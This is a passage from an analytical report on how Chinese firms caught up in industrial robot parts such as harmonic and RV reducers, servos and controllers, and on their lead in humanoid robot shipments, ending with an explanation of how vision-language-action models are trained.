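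However, Chinese makers are moving into the high end. Their share of robots in car plants rose by nine percentage points in one year, and Estun now sells arms that lift more than a tonne. Low profits are to be expected whether the industry is on its way to taking over the world market by cutting prices or is stuck in cheap products with too many firms.

The figures for 2024 supported the first reading, and those for 2025 slightly support the second, because foreign makers grew faster in a year when car makers bought a record number of robots. If Chinese makers' share in car plants passes half while car makers are still buying heavily, Japanese and European makers will have lost the customers they were best at serving.

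## Which parts of an industrial robot took followers longest?

Chinese firms were able to win most of their home robot market with Japanese gears inside many of their robots, because a robot maker can buy its parts abroad. Chinese parts makers went from almost nothing to most of the home market for harmonic reducers, the small gears in a robot's wrist and forearm, in at most about 14 years. They still have only about a third of the home market for RV reducers, the heavy gears in the base and shoulder. Chinese engineers consider the gap in software wider than the gap in hardware.

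Reducers, servo motors and controllers made up about 70% of a robot's cost in 2022, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company. Most arms have six joints, each with its own motor and reducer.

### Harmonic reducers

In a harmonic reducer, a thin-walled steel cup with teeth around the outside of its rim sits inside a rigid ring with teeth on the inside. An oval plug inside the cup pushes the rim outwards, so that the cup's teeth mesh with the ring's at the two ends of the oval. As the motor turns the plug, these two places travel around the ring.

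The cup has slightly fewer teeth than the ring, say 100 against 102. During one turn of the motor, each meshing point passes all 102 of the ring's teeth, and each of them needs a tooth from the cup. The cup has only 100, so it ends up two teeth behind where it started. Two teeth are a fiftieth of its circumference, so the motor has to turn 50 times to turn the joint once. With F teeth on the flexible cup and R on the rigid ring,

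reduction = F / (R − F)

A reduction of 100 to 1 would need 200 teeth meshing with 202. Many teeth mesh at once, which keeps the gear's play below half an arcminute (a 120th of a degree), or about 0.15 mm at the end of a one-metre arm.

The mechanism has been public since 1959, when the American engineer C. Walton Musser received a patent on it. Harmonic Drive Systems, a Tokyo company founded in 1970, became the leading maker.

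The hard part is making the cup last. Its wall bends out and back twice on every turn of the motor, which at 2,000 turns a minute is almost two billion times in 8,000 hours. A crack can start from a speck of impurity in the steel or a scratch left by a cutting tool. The gear's life therefore depends on the purity of the steel, heat treatment that hardens the teeth but leaves the wall springy, and the surface finish. A firm could copy the drawing exactly but use slightly worse steel, and get a gear that passes every test when new but cracks years too early.

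Leaderdrive, founded in 2011 and based in Suzhou, was the first Chinese company to make harmonic reducers on an industrial scale, according to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*. Its closest Chinese rival, Laifual, began development in 2013 and sold its first product line in 2015 (*歷史及公司架構*, the company history in its draft prospectus).

Estimates of Chinese makers' share of the home market for harmonic reducers in 2020 differ widely. According to Leaderdrive's profile on the Shanghai Stock Exchange website, the company alone had over 60% of the market and sold more than 110,000 reducers. Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30* puts the share of all Chinese makers at 10%. Both figures are probably wrong. China Insights Consultancy (CIC), a research firm that Laifual paid for market data, estimates that robots in China used about 700,000 harmonic reducers in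 2021. Leaderdrive's 2020 sales would have been around 15% of that number.

CIC's figures for 2025 appear in *行業概覽* ("Industry overview"), another chapter of Laifual's draft prospectus. The chapter doesn't name the other firms, but the founding dates and locations it gives identify them as Leaderdrive and Harmonic Drive Systems.

| | Reducers sold for robots in China, 2025 | Share of units | Share of revenue | Revenue per reducer (yuan) |
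|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderdrive | 374,000 | 27.5% | 27.6% | 960 |
| Laifual | 291,000 | 21.4% | 12.9% | 570 |
| Two Shenzhen firms | 305,000 | 22.4% | 14.9% | 620 |
| Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan) | 60,000 | 4.4% | 8.8% | 1,900 |

So Chinese makers had at least 71% of the market by units and 55% by revenue. *Closing the Loop* (Chavez Calva, 2026), an economist's compilation of industry figures, gives a Chinese share of just over 40%, which looks too low. The four Chinese firms in the table sold 970,000 reducers. For that to be 40% of the market, total sales would have to be 2.4 million, or almost seven for every industrial robot that Chinese factories installed in 2025. A six-axis arm uses about three of these reducers on average, because its heavier joints use RV reducers instead.

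The Japanese firm Harmonic Drive Systems still leads the world market for harmonic drives. Cheung (2025), in *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimates its 2023 share at about 85%. But Cheung's figures total more than 100%, since they also include 15% for Leaderdrive and 1 to 5% each for several smaller Chinese firms. MarketPublishers' *Global Harmonic Drive Market Research Report 2026 (Status and Outlook)* estimates the two leaders' combined share at just over 63% of revenue, which would leave Harmonic Drive Systems with roughly half the market.

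### RV reducers

In a rotary vector (RV) reducer, the motor drives a small set of ordinary gears, and these turn crankshafts that push lobed discs around inside a ring of steel pins. Each disc has one lobe fewer than there are pins, so it rotates backward by one lobe with each turn of the crankshafts. Many pins share the load. According to CIC, RV reducers have a maximum torque of 28,000 newton metres, against 1,000 for harmonic reducers. Robots therefore use RV reducers in the joints that carry the arm's weight.

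Teijin Seiki, a Japanese company that later became part of Nabtesco, started developing RV reducers in 1986. An RV reducer contains 20 to 30 precision parts, and an error in any of them affects the rest, according to *The Technical Gap in Chinese Robot Reducers* in zanerobotics, an engineer's newsletter. It puts the tolerance for the teeth of the lobed disc at about a thousandth of a millimetre, ten times tighter than for the cup of a harmonic reducer. Fitters also have to adjust the clearances by feel during assembly, a skill that takes years to learn. These figures come from one engineer, but having more parts would alone make RV reducers harder to produce consistently than harmonic reducers.

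*我国高档数控机床与机器人产业十年发展回顾及展望* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year review of China's machine tool and robot industries in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, reports in its chapter on achievements that Chinese RV reducers have reached advanced international levels of accuracy and service life and have broken the foreign monopoly. Its chapter on challenges reports that the heavy-duty ones are still behind in consistency and reliability, and that robot makers still mainly use Nabtesco's. Both could be true if Chinese firms can make excellent RV reducers, but not yet consistently.

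DIGITIMES exaggerated when it reported in 2022 that RV reducers were the one core part Chinese robot makers still had to import. Fine Motion, a company in Zhejiang province, had 18.89% of the Chinese market in 2023, according to KrASIA's *Valued at RMB 3 billion, this Zhejiang advanced manufacturer*, and Chavez Calva puts the share of all Chinese makers at 25 to 35%. Nabtesco has about 60% of the Chinese market, according to zanerobotics. Estimates of its world share range from just over 40% (*Global RV Reducer Market 2025 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application*) to Nabtesco's own claim of about 60% of medium and large robot joints.

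Cheung quotes the chief scientist of Chietom, a Beijing maker of RV reducers, who estimates that over 80% of RV reducers are now made in China. This estimate fits the other figures only if it includes the output of foreign-owned plants in China, and perhaps not even then. Cheung adds that China still imports about 90% of the equipment for making the reducers, mostly from Japan.

### Servo motors and controllers

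A servo motor works with an encoder, which measures the angle of its shaft, and a drive, which compares that angle with the commanded one and corrects the motor's current thousands of times a second. The motor has to be small and strong, and must not shake when the load changes.

Japanese and European firms led in servos, and Chinese firms have had about 25 years to catch up, counting from Estun's first drive in 2001. Chen and colleagues judge that Chinese firms can now supply low-end and mid-range servo motors but still lag far behind in high-end ones, which robot makers import. Estimates for humanoid robots conflict too much to be useful. Chavez Calva reports that the Chinese share of servo motors for humanoids is under 10%, while Cheung reports that Chinese firms supply over half of China's market for the kinds of motor that humanoids use.

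Besides planning the arm's path, the controller has to calculate how hard each motor must push, which is difficult because the load on each joint changes as the arm stretches out or speeds up. The controller's hardware is a fairly ordinary industrial computer, so most of the difficulty is in the mathematics and in tuning it to a particular arm.

This gave small Chinese firms a way in. According to *Business*, a chapter of its draft Hong Kong prospectus, one welding-robot maker started in 2012 as a supplier of controllers and electrical systems and launched its first complete robot in 2018. Figures for the whole market are scarce. The website CMGM puts Chinese makers' share of controllers at about 60% in 2024 but adds that about 85% of the chips inside them are imported. Both numbers are rough, but if they are about right, China has largely shifted its dependence from foreign controllers to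 the foreign chips inside them.

The same problem affects the self-sufficiency rates that robot makers publish. Chen and colleagues cite an industry estimate that leading Chinese robot firms get more than 80% of their core parts from Chinese suppliers. Chavez Calva reports over 95% for Estun, but the parts listed are servo motors, drives, controllers and mechanical structures, and don't include reducers. A firm can therefore report 95% self-sufficiency and still need Nabtesco's reducers to ship a heavy arm.

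### Parts that China still imports

Unlike most industrial arms, humanoid robots need screws that turn a motor's rotation into straight movement, because many of their joints are driven by pushing or pulling along a line. A ball screw does this with a threaded shaft, a nut and steel balls rolling between them. A planetary roller screw uses threaded rollers instead of balls. The rollers touch the shaft along many threads at once, so the screw can carry much more weight than a ball screw of the same size and withstand the shock of a footstep. But the shaft, the nut and every roller need precisely ground threads that match one another.

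Four out of five planetary roller screws sold in China in 2023 were imported, according to Cheung. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK had 90% of the Chinese market for high-end ball screws. Several Chinese machine tool suppliers have started making roller screws, and the 2023 figure predates most of the boom in humanoid robots, so the import share may well have fallen since.

Chinese makers have caught up further in encoders, but foreign companies, led by Tamagawa Seiki of Japan and Heidenhain of Germany, hold nearly half the Chinese market, and the largest Chinese maker has about 9%. Chen and colleagues also list high-precision bearings and encoders among the parts that Chinese machine tool makers still import. China's overall import dependence in machine tools fell from 35.7% in 2012 to 21.1% in 2024, but the remaining imports include the tools that make the best gears and screws.

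Rhodium Group's *Assessing Made in China 2025* (2025), a study of the plan's target industries by an American research firm, found a similar pattern across the economy. China still depends on imports in a few areas where foreign firms have kept their most advanced technology outside the country, and its industrial upgrading has sometimes increased its demand for highly specialised imports. For example, a factory that starts making RV reducers imports grinding machines instead of gears.

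### Software and process knowledge

A robot arm also needs software that lets engineers program it, test programs on a simulated production line before stopping the real one, and run a particular process well. In welding, for example, the right current, wire speed, travel speed and angle depend on the metal, its thickness and the shape of the joint. Robot makers keep libraries of settings that have worked, and add to them with every installation. A firm whose robots have welded car bodies for 40 years has already dealt with most of the difficult cases, and its customers' engineers have written thousands of programs in its language.

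Chen and colleagues see software lagging behind hardware across the whole robot industry, as UBS did in cobots in 2022. They call the software gap "more obvious" and write that foreign companies and international open-source projects still dominate operating systems, development environments and simulation platforms.

These are expert judgements, not measurements, and they combine dependence on open-source software with dependence on foreign companies' products. A foreign company can withdraw a simulation package or refuse to sell it, but nobody can stop a Chinese firm from using open-source software it has already downloaded. Chinese firms are also writing their own software. Estun has released a robot operating system and a programming language, which it developed with Cognibotics, and it got part of its welding expertise by buying Cloos. Cheung considers simulation and AI training tools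 a particular weakness, but that concerns software for robots that learn.

Welding robots offer some firmer evidence. The welding-robot maker that started in controllers reports that its robots stay within 0.06 mm of the intended path, compared with an industry average of 0.08 mm. Yet *Industry Overview*, the market chapter of the same draft prospectus, uses Frost & Sullivan data to put the price of Chinese welding robots at 50,000 to 70,000 yuan and foreign ones at 200,000 to 250,000. If buyers paid mainly for accuracy, a Chinese robot this accurate would not be so much cheaper. Some of the difference must come from size and equipment, and some from China's price war. The rest is presumably what customers will pay for software, service and a record of reliability.

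The prospectus calls the company the largest Chinese maker of welding robots, with revenue of 170 million yuan in 2025. The world's five largest makers, all foreign, each had revenue of between 1.6 and 2.9 billion yuan. At average prices, the Chinese leader's revenue equals about 2,800 robots, and that of the smallest of the five equals about 7,000. The five largest Chinese brands had combined revenue of 658 million yuan, equivalent to 7% of the Chinese market for welding robots, even though Chinese makers sell more than half of all robots in China.

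Chen and colleagues report that foreign brands also account for the great majority of robots in stamping, body welding, painting and final assembly, the four main processes of a car plant. Chinese makers supplied 31% of the robots that China's car industry bought in 2024, so many of their robots must be doing other jobs, such as handling parts or making batteries.

### How long each part has taken

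The starting dates below are approximate because they are based on an early Chinese supplier or product. A part counts as reaching parity when Chinese suppliers have half of China's market by units. For RV reducers, the starting date is based on zanerobotics' estimate that Chinese development began 20 to 30 years after Japan's.

| | Start in China | Chinese share of the home market | Years to parity |
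|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 2012 | about 60% (2024) | at most about 12 |
| Harmonic reducers | 2011 | at least 71% (2025) | at most about 14 |
| Servo motors and drives | 2001 | high-end ones still imported | 25 so far at the high end |
| RV reducers | 2006 to 2016 | 25 to 35% | 10 to 20 so far |
| Planetary roller screws | unclear | about 20% (2023) | not yet |
| Software and process knowledge | unclear | no reliable figure | not yet |

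Controllers and harmonic reducers could easily swap places in the ranking, because the controller figure is weak and some Chinese firms probably made controllers before 2012. Servos have the longest count mainly because Chinese firms started on them first. The ranking is firmer for RV reducers, which are well behind harmonic reducers even though the same robot makers buy both.

### Why some parts were harder to copy

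Patents explain little of the delay. Musser's patent had expired by the mid-1970s, about 35 years before Leaderdrive existed. Nabtesco's early RV patents have expired too, but Zanerobotics points out that Nabtesco holds many later ones on structures, manufacturing processes and testing, and that Chinese makers have to design around them. Doing so must take time and money, but it didn't stop Fine Motion, which has 84 patents of its own, from winning almost a fifth of the Chinese market.

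Secrecy is harder to rule out as an explanation. A rival can buy a reducer, take it apart and measure it, but can't tell from the parts how long the steel was in the furnace or in what order the maker ground the surfaces. Rhodium Group's finding fits the view that leaders can protect a technology by keeping its production at home. But companies may keep their most difficult products at home because these need their most experienced workers. If so, the difficulty would protect the lead wherever the factory was.

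Knowledge that people gain only by doing the work seems to matter more. If secrets were the main obstacle, a Chinese firm that had learned them should be able to make good RV reducers every time, but Chen and colleagues find that the remaining weakness is consistency. Access to machinery doesn't explain that weakness either, because Chinese RV makers already buy most of their equipment from Japan. In harmonic reducers, where Chinese firms now make hundreds of thousands a year, practice is bringing quick improvements. Laifual Drive's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that the cost of a reducer fell from 482 to 351 yuan in a year, although some of that came from selling smaller ones. A better cutting process has also reduced machining time for its main components to under 15 minutes.

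Reliability records take years to build, however much a company spends. Gasgoo estimates that a newcomer to harmonic reducers needs three to five years of development and testing before it can produce them steadily in volume, and zanerobotics says an RV reducer needs at least two to three years of field operation. Chen and colleagues report that the best Chinese robots now average 120,000 hours between failures, up from 20,000 a decade ago. That is almost 14 years of nonstop operation, so the makers must have estimated the figure from many robots over shorter periods. Such an estimate can miss faults that appear only when parts wear out, so a car maker can learn how a robot behaves in its tenth year only from robots that are ten years old.

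Long experience alone doesn't explain which parts took followers longest, because Chinese firms caught up first in harmonic reducers, where the leader had the bigger head start. Harmonic Drive Systems began about 40 years before Leaderdrive, whereas Nabtesco's predecessor began only 20 to 30 years before its Chinese rivals.

The number of precision parts partly explains that, and so does the difference in customers. Harmonic reducers go into cobots and light arms, which Chinese robot makers were already selling in large numbers. RV reducers go into heavy arms, where the main buyers, including Fanuc, ABB and Yaskawa, mostly specify Nabtesco's. Robot makers hesitate to use a Chinese RV reducer without a track record, which its maker can't build until they use it. Korean toolmakers had much the same problem.

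Roller screws may show whether manufacturing difficulty or a lack of customers slows followers more. They are at least as hard to grind as the parts of an RV reducer, but their buyers are new humanoid makers, many of them Chinese, with no established supplier. If Chinese screws take over the market within a few years, a lack of customers was probably the main obstacle in RV reducers too.

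## Who leads in humanoid robots?

Chinese makers shipped 95 to 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to the three counts that give a figure. Most of the firms now buying roller screws for humanoids are also Chinese. Ten years earlier, the best-known humanoids came from Honda in Japan and Boston Dynamics in the United States, and no company sold humanoids in large numbers. Most of the humanoids now being shipped go to laboratories, shows and shops, and few do factory work.

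### From Honda to Unitree

Frey and colleagues trace the early history. In Japan, Ichiro Kato's group built WABOT-1, a full-size humanoid, in the early 1970s. Honda's P2, shown in 1996, was the first self-contained two-legged robot to walk under the control of an onboard computer, and it led to ASIMO, the most famous humanoid of its time. In the United States, Marc Raibert worked on machines that balance by moving, as a runner does, whereas earlier ones always kept their weight over their feet. He founded Boston Dynamics, which built the four-legged BigDog and the humanoid Atlas.

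Those Boston Dynamics machines were hydraulic. They leaked, as the first factory arms had, and they wasted energy and cost a lot to build and maintain. Electric motors were hard to use in legs because they needed heavy gearing. With a gear ratio of N, anyone pushing on the joint from outside feels the motor's rotor as if its inertia were N² times larger:

J(joint) = N² × J(rotor)

A gearbox multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by the square of the gear ratio, which is 10,000 at 100 to 1 and 100 at 10 to 1. A heavily geared leg therefore can't yield when the foot lands, and the shock goes into the gear teeth.

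In the past decade, engineers solved this with wide, flat motors, shaped like drone motors, that are strong enough to need only light gearing. The joint yields on impact, and the motor's current shows how hard the joint is pushing, so the robot needs no separate force sensor. Frey and colleagues say open-source designs for such joints helped start a boom in legged robots, and they name the Hangzhou company Unitree as a leading example.

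So a follower could build a walking robot without the harmonic and RV reducers that held Chinese arm makers back. But with light gearing, the motor must work harder to hold a heavy load still. That matters more in a car plant than in a laboratory or a dance show, and some humanoids still use reducers and roller screws.

American research helped foreign rivals here too. Bethel and colleagues describe research on four-legged robots, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, that became a commercial product abroad. The American product from the same research costs about sixty times as much and sells in much smaller numbers.

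Unitree also had experience with four-legged robots. According to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, it sold 2,403 of them in 2022, a year before it launched its first humanoid, the H1. It sold five humanoids in 2023, 410 in 2024 and more than 5,500 in 2025. AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in February 2023, shipped about 5,000 in 2025. Neither company had to take customers from Honda or Boston Dynamics, because Honda never put ASIMO on general sale and the hydraulic Atlas was a research machine.

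By August 2026 Chinese robots were not behind at running. The Tien Kung Ultra, from Beijing, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Knowledge of how to make robots run spreads easily, because the usual method is to train a small neural network in a simulator and much of the software is open source.

### How many humanoids, and whose?

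No official statistics cover humanoid robots, so counts come from research firms, industry bodies and manufacturers, and those for 2025 differ widely.

| 2025 | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | UBTech | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia (shipments) | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Counterpoint (installations) | about 16,000 | about 5,100 | about 4,300 | about 800 | just under 800 |
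| IDC (shipments) | over 18,000 | | | | |
| Unitree's own count | | | over 5,500 | | |

Omdia's figures for Chinese makers come from TechNode (2026), and the IDC total comes from IDC (2026). Counterpoint's unit counts are calculated from the shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026).

Omdia and Counterpoint agree about AgiBot, but both put Unitree's shipments more than a fifth below the company's own figure. Unitree (2026) published that figure to correct rumours and said it counted robots actually shipped. The figure covers only two-legged models, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* (2026), so wheeled robots can't explain the difference. Unitree was preparing to sell shares at the time, which gave it a motive to overstate its shipments but also put its accounts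 under scrutiny. Its own count is probably the most accurate, and if so, Omdia's and Counterpoint's world totals are at least a thousand robots too low.

The estimates for Tesla differ more. Omdia gives Tesla and its American rivals Figure and Agility Robotics 150 robots each. The estimates may differ because Counterpoint counted installations, which could include Optimus robots that Tesla built for itself, while Omdia counted shipments. By either count, the Americans were far behind in units.

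For the first half of 2026 the highest count is more than double the lowest.

| First half of 2026 | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | Chinese makers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | over 97% |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | at least 86% |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | | 95% |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | over 41,000 | | | 97% |

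The top row comes from TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Counterpoint's 86% is the combined share of the five largest makers, all Chinese. The last row follows from Zhang Feng's statement that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids, reported in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that a Chinese alliance that promotes uses for humanoids claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers.

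Counterpoint's number looks much more plausible than Zhang's. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) says that AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September 2026, and Counterpoint's AgiBot figures for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 19,400. This is only weak confirmation, since Counterpoint may get its data from AgiBot. For Zhang's total to be right, Chinese makers other than AgiBot and Unitree would have had to ship more than 23,000 robots in six months, but Counterpoint found about 5,000. A looser definition of "humanoid" might explain part of the gap. Noetix, a Beijing start-up, sells a humanoid for under $1,600, and a count that included every machine of that kind would be much higher.

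China's share also depends on whether robots are counted by maker or by buyer. IDC found that 77.9% of the robots went to China, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), while Chinese makers supplied 95% of the same total, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). If Chinese makers supplied everything sold in China, they exported roughly 4,300 humanoids in six months, or 18% of their shipments.

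Makers shipped another 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000. These are Counterpoint's latest figures, reported in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). AgiBot had 28.8% of the quarter's shipments, Unitree 26.1% and UBTech, a Shenzhen company, 19.8%. Booster Robotics and Galbot, also Chinese, had about 5% each. UBTech's shipments rose from about 1,000 in the previous six months to about 3,200 in the third quarter, mostly because of a new series of robots for greeting and guiding visitors.

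### Why Chinese humanoids are cheap

Unitree's average price fell by more than 70% in two years.

| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 5 | 410 | over 5,500 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,700 | 167,600 |

Part of the fall in price comes from selling smaller robots. The H1 is full-size, while the G1, launched in 2024, is medium-sized and now sells for about $13,500. But Unitree also made similar price cuts to its four-legged robots, from $45,000 to under $2,000 over six years, according to Bethel and colleagues. Boston Dynamics began selling its four-legged Spot in 2020 for $74,500.

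Unitree sold its robots for more than they cost to make. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that Unitree's gross margin was 60% in 2025. The robot arm maker Estun's was 28% in 2024. Unitree's average humanoid sold for $25,000, so it cost about $10,000 to make if the 60% margin held for humanoids.

Chinese humanoids are cheap partly because they use strong, light motors, batteries, cameras and distance sensors, which Chinese factories already made in huge numbers for electric cars and drones. According to Grant-Chapman and colleagues, having these suppliers nearby also lets robot designers get specialised parts quickly and cheaply. Unitree designs its own motors, reducers and laser distance sensors, so it can change a joint without waiting for a supplier to agree. It had four humanoid models on sale a little over two years after launching the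 first.

The best guide to what a humanoid would cost to make in the United States is the SemiAnalysis estimate for robot arms, whose materials cost more than twice as much there as in China. Humanoids use the same kinds of parts in more joints, so the ratio is probably not much better for them. If an American maker's costs were double Unitree's $10,000, selling at Unitree's average price of $25,000 would leave little money for research.

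American makers don't fully face that choice, because they buy many of their parts in Asia. According to Bethel and colleagues, nobody in the United States winds the motors for humanoid joints, and batteries, cameras and onboard computers often come from abroad too. An American humanoid built from imported parts should cost less than the SemiAnalysis ratio implies, but its maker depends on the country it is competing with.

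Bethel and colleagues see an opportunity for American firms to design hardware and software together, which they think suppliers of cheap foreign parts generally don't do. That may be true of parts suppliers, but the argument is weaker against Unitree, which makes its own joints and writes the software that moves them.

### What buyers use them for

Research institutions, universities and individual developers account for 74% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, while industry accounts for 9% of its humanoid sales. If 9% of Unitree's 868 million yuan of humanoid revenue in 2025 came from industry, that would be about 78 million yuan, or $11 million. In 2024 Unitree sold no humanoids to industrial customers, according to Jiemian's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*.

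The rest of the market is less extreme. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance, such as greeting visitors or fetching medicine in an unstaffed pharmacy, accounted for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses were above 70% in the Smart Analytics Global count. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to dance at events.

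Manufacturing's 13% comes to about 2,900 robots worldwide in six months. Chinese factories alone install that many industrial robots in three days.

Some of the other demand is solid. A university that buys a G1 for experiments gets a robot suited to that use. AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, and Galbot's pharmacy robots have moved from a pilot to regular operation. Demand for robots that collect training data is less secure, because it will last only as long as investors and governments keep funding the later robots that the data is meant to train.

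Forecasters have underestimated the number of humanoids and probably overestimated the share that will go to factories. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 humanoids to 50,000, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). In January, Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and car making to account for 72% of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics accounted for 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple within about a year.

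### Factory trials

AgiBot reports that its robots sort good products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). How much this shows depends on the number of attempts. If a robot makes no mistakes in n tries, then at 95% confidence its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After a thousand perfect sorts, it could still be as high as one in 330, which could be too many errors on a line that handles thousands of phones a day.

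AgiBot also reports that its first workstation took four months to set up, while later copies took one to two weeks. Much of the cost of automating a job is engineering time, so this is a large saving. But it applies to repeating a job the robot already does, and the argument for humanoids is that they can switch to new jobs.

Other Chinese trials include Galbot's tests on production lines at the battery maker CATL and UBTech's robots in several car plants. In the United States, Figure reported in late 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's South Carolina plant in about 1,250 hours. That is an average of one part every 50 seconds, for a single repetitive job that a conventional robot arm could also do. In Berlin, Mercedes-Benz began testing humanoids from the Texan company Apptronik in 2025.

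All these accounts come from firms with something to sell, and a video of a working robot doesn't show who is controlling it. Grant-Chapman and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that many of the uses on display needed a person to pilot the robot remotely, and that the leading Chinese firms were at best years away from true autonomy. A simple payback formula shows how much this matters:

payback in years = P / (s × h × W − c)

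P is the robot's price, s its speed as a fraction of a person's, h the number of shifts it works, W the yearly cost of one worker on one shift, and c the yearly cost of supervision and repairs. Suppose a $25,000 robot works two shifts at half a person's speed, in a place where a worker costs $15,000 a year. It then does $15,000 worth of work a year. If supervision and repairs cost $5,000 a year, the robot pays for itself in two and a half years. If it needs its own remote operator on both shifts, at the same wage, c is at least $30,000 and the robot never pays for itself.

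At an American wage of $60,000 and with $5,000 of upkeep, the same robot would pay for itself in less than six months. Humanoids that could replace factory workers should therefore sell fastest in high-wage countries, but more than three quarters go to China. Import barriers and slower buyers may explain some of this, though one would also expect it if few of the robots do a worker's job yet.

### Is it a real lead?

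Chinese makers lead in units by a very wide margin, and in revenue too, since their foreign rivals sell so little. Some people doubt this lead means much. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned in November 2025 that the country's more than 150 humanoid makers, many with similar products, risked flooding the market. Grant-Chapman and colleagues add that factories may decide simpler, cheaper robots are good enough.

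AgiBot's plans fit the warning. In July 2026 it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots that year. By Counterpoint's figures, it shipped about 14,300 humanoids in the first nine months. Unless the target includes many robots that aren't humanoids, AgiBot would need to ship more than five times as many in the fourth quarter as in the third to meet it.

Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. UBTech lost 339 million yuan in the first half, when it sold 921 full-size humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026) attributes humanoid makers' lack of profit to heavy research spending.

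State buyers help, but the known orders are modest. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that also invests in Unitree, bought $17 million worth of humanoids from several makers in 2025, a year when Unitree's humanoid revenue was about $120 million. State-funded universities and data centres probably matter more, but nobody has separated their purchases from private ones.

Overcapacity could hurt the companies without hurting China's position. If half the makers fail, the survivors can hire their engineers and keep using the same suppliers. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also expect Chinese firms to adapt fastest if robots with wheels or some other shape win out over humanoids, because the same motors and much of the same software would carry over. The American robot industry of the early 1980s is a counterexample, since it also overbuilt and then lost out to Japanese makers. But American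 makers had small sales at home, whereas most of the world's buyers are now in China, and local governments there are reluctant to let makers close.

Toyota could still strengthen Japan's position in humanoid robots. It plans to put 400,000 robots into its own and its suppliers' plants, spending up to $6.4 billion a year from 2028, according to The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026). The planned number of robots is nearly as large as Japan's current stock of industrial robots. It includes humanoids, other robots and replacements for existing machines, although Infox.ru described all 400,000 as humanoids. If Toyota develops its humanoids with Japanese makers, they would have the kind of demanding first customer that Korean robot makers lacked.

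China leads in production, where the evidence is strongest. It took the lead within about three years of its first commercial humanoids, much faster than in industrial arms, because there was no established maker to displace. In adoption, China has the most humanoids, but too few of them work in factories for any country to be meaningfully ahead in industrial use. In invention, Chinese makers have matched or passed the old leaders at making robots run, but that is little evidence of whether a robot can use its hands on an unfamiliar job without a remote operator.

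## How large is the gap in robot-learning software?

Whether a humanoid can do an unfamiliar job with its hands depends mostly on its software. American developers built the first models that turn camera images and an instruction into movement. Chinese developers have since caught up with the best American models that anyone can download, usually within months. The strongest American models are closed, and it is much harder to judge how far ahead they are.

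### From pictures and words to movement

Most vision-language-action models start as vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on internet images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Google's PaliGemma, with about 3 billion parameters, is a popular choice. These networks can find a red mug in a picture, but they have not been trained to move a robot arm.

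Next, people show the robot what to do. An operator typically moves one arm by hand while an identical arm copies it, and a computer records the joint positions and camera images. For *RoboDojo*, a benchmark for robot models, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 demonstrations of each real-robot task this way, with four operators and cameras on the robot's head and each wrist.

Developers then add an output stage that produces movements. The simplest kind treats movement like text. It divides each joint's range into, say, 256 steps, and the network picks a step the way a language model picks the next word. A newer kind, which the Californian company Physical Intelligence used in its model π0, is called flow matching. It produces a short sequence of movements in one go. Training takes a demonstrated sequence a and some random noise ε, and mixes them in proportion t, between 0 and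 1:

x = (1 − t)ε + t·a

The network takes the mixture x, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In use, the robot starts from pure noise and takes a few small steps in the predicted direction to reach a usable movement. Flow matching helps because people do the same job in different ways. If half the operators reach round an obstacle to the left and half to the right, a network that learned the average would send the robot straight into it, while flow matching can produce either route.

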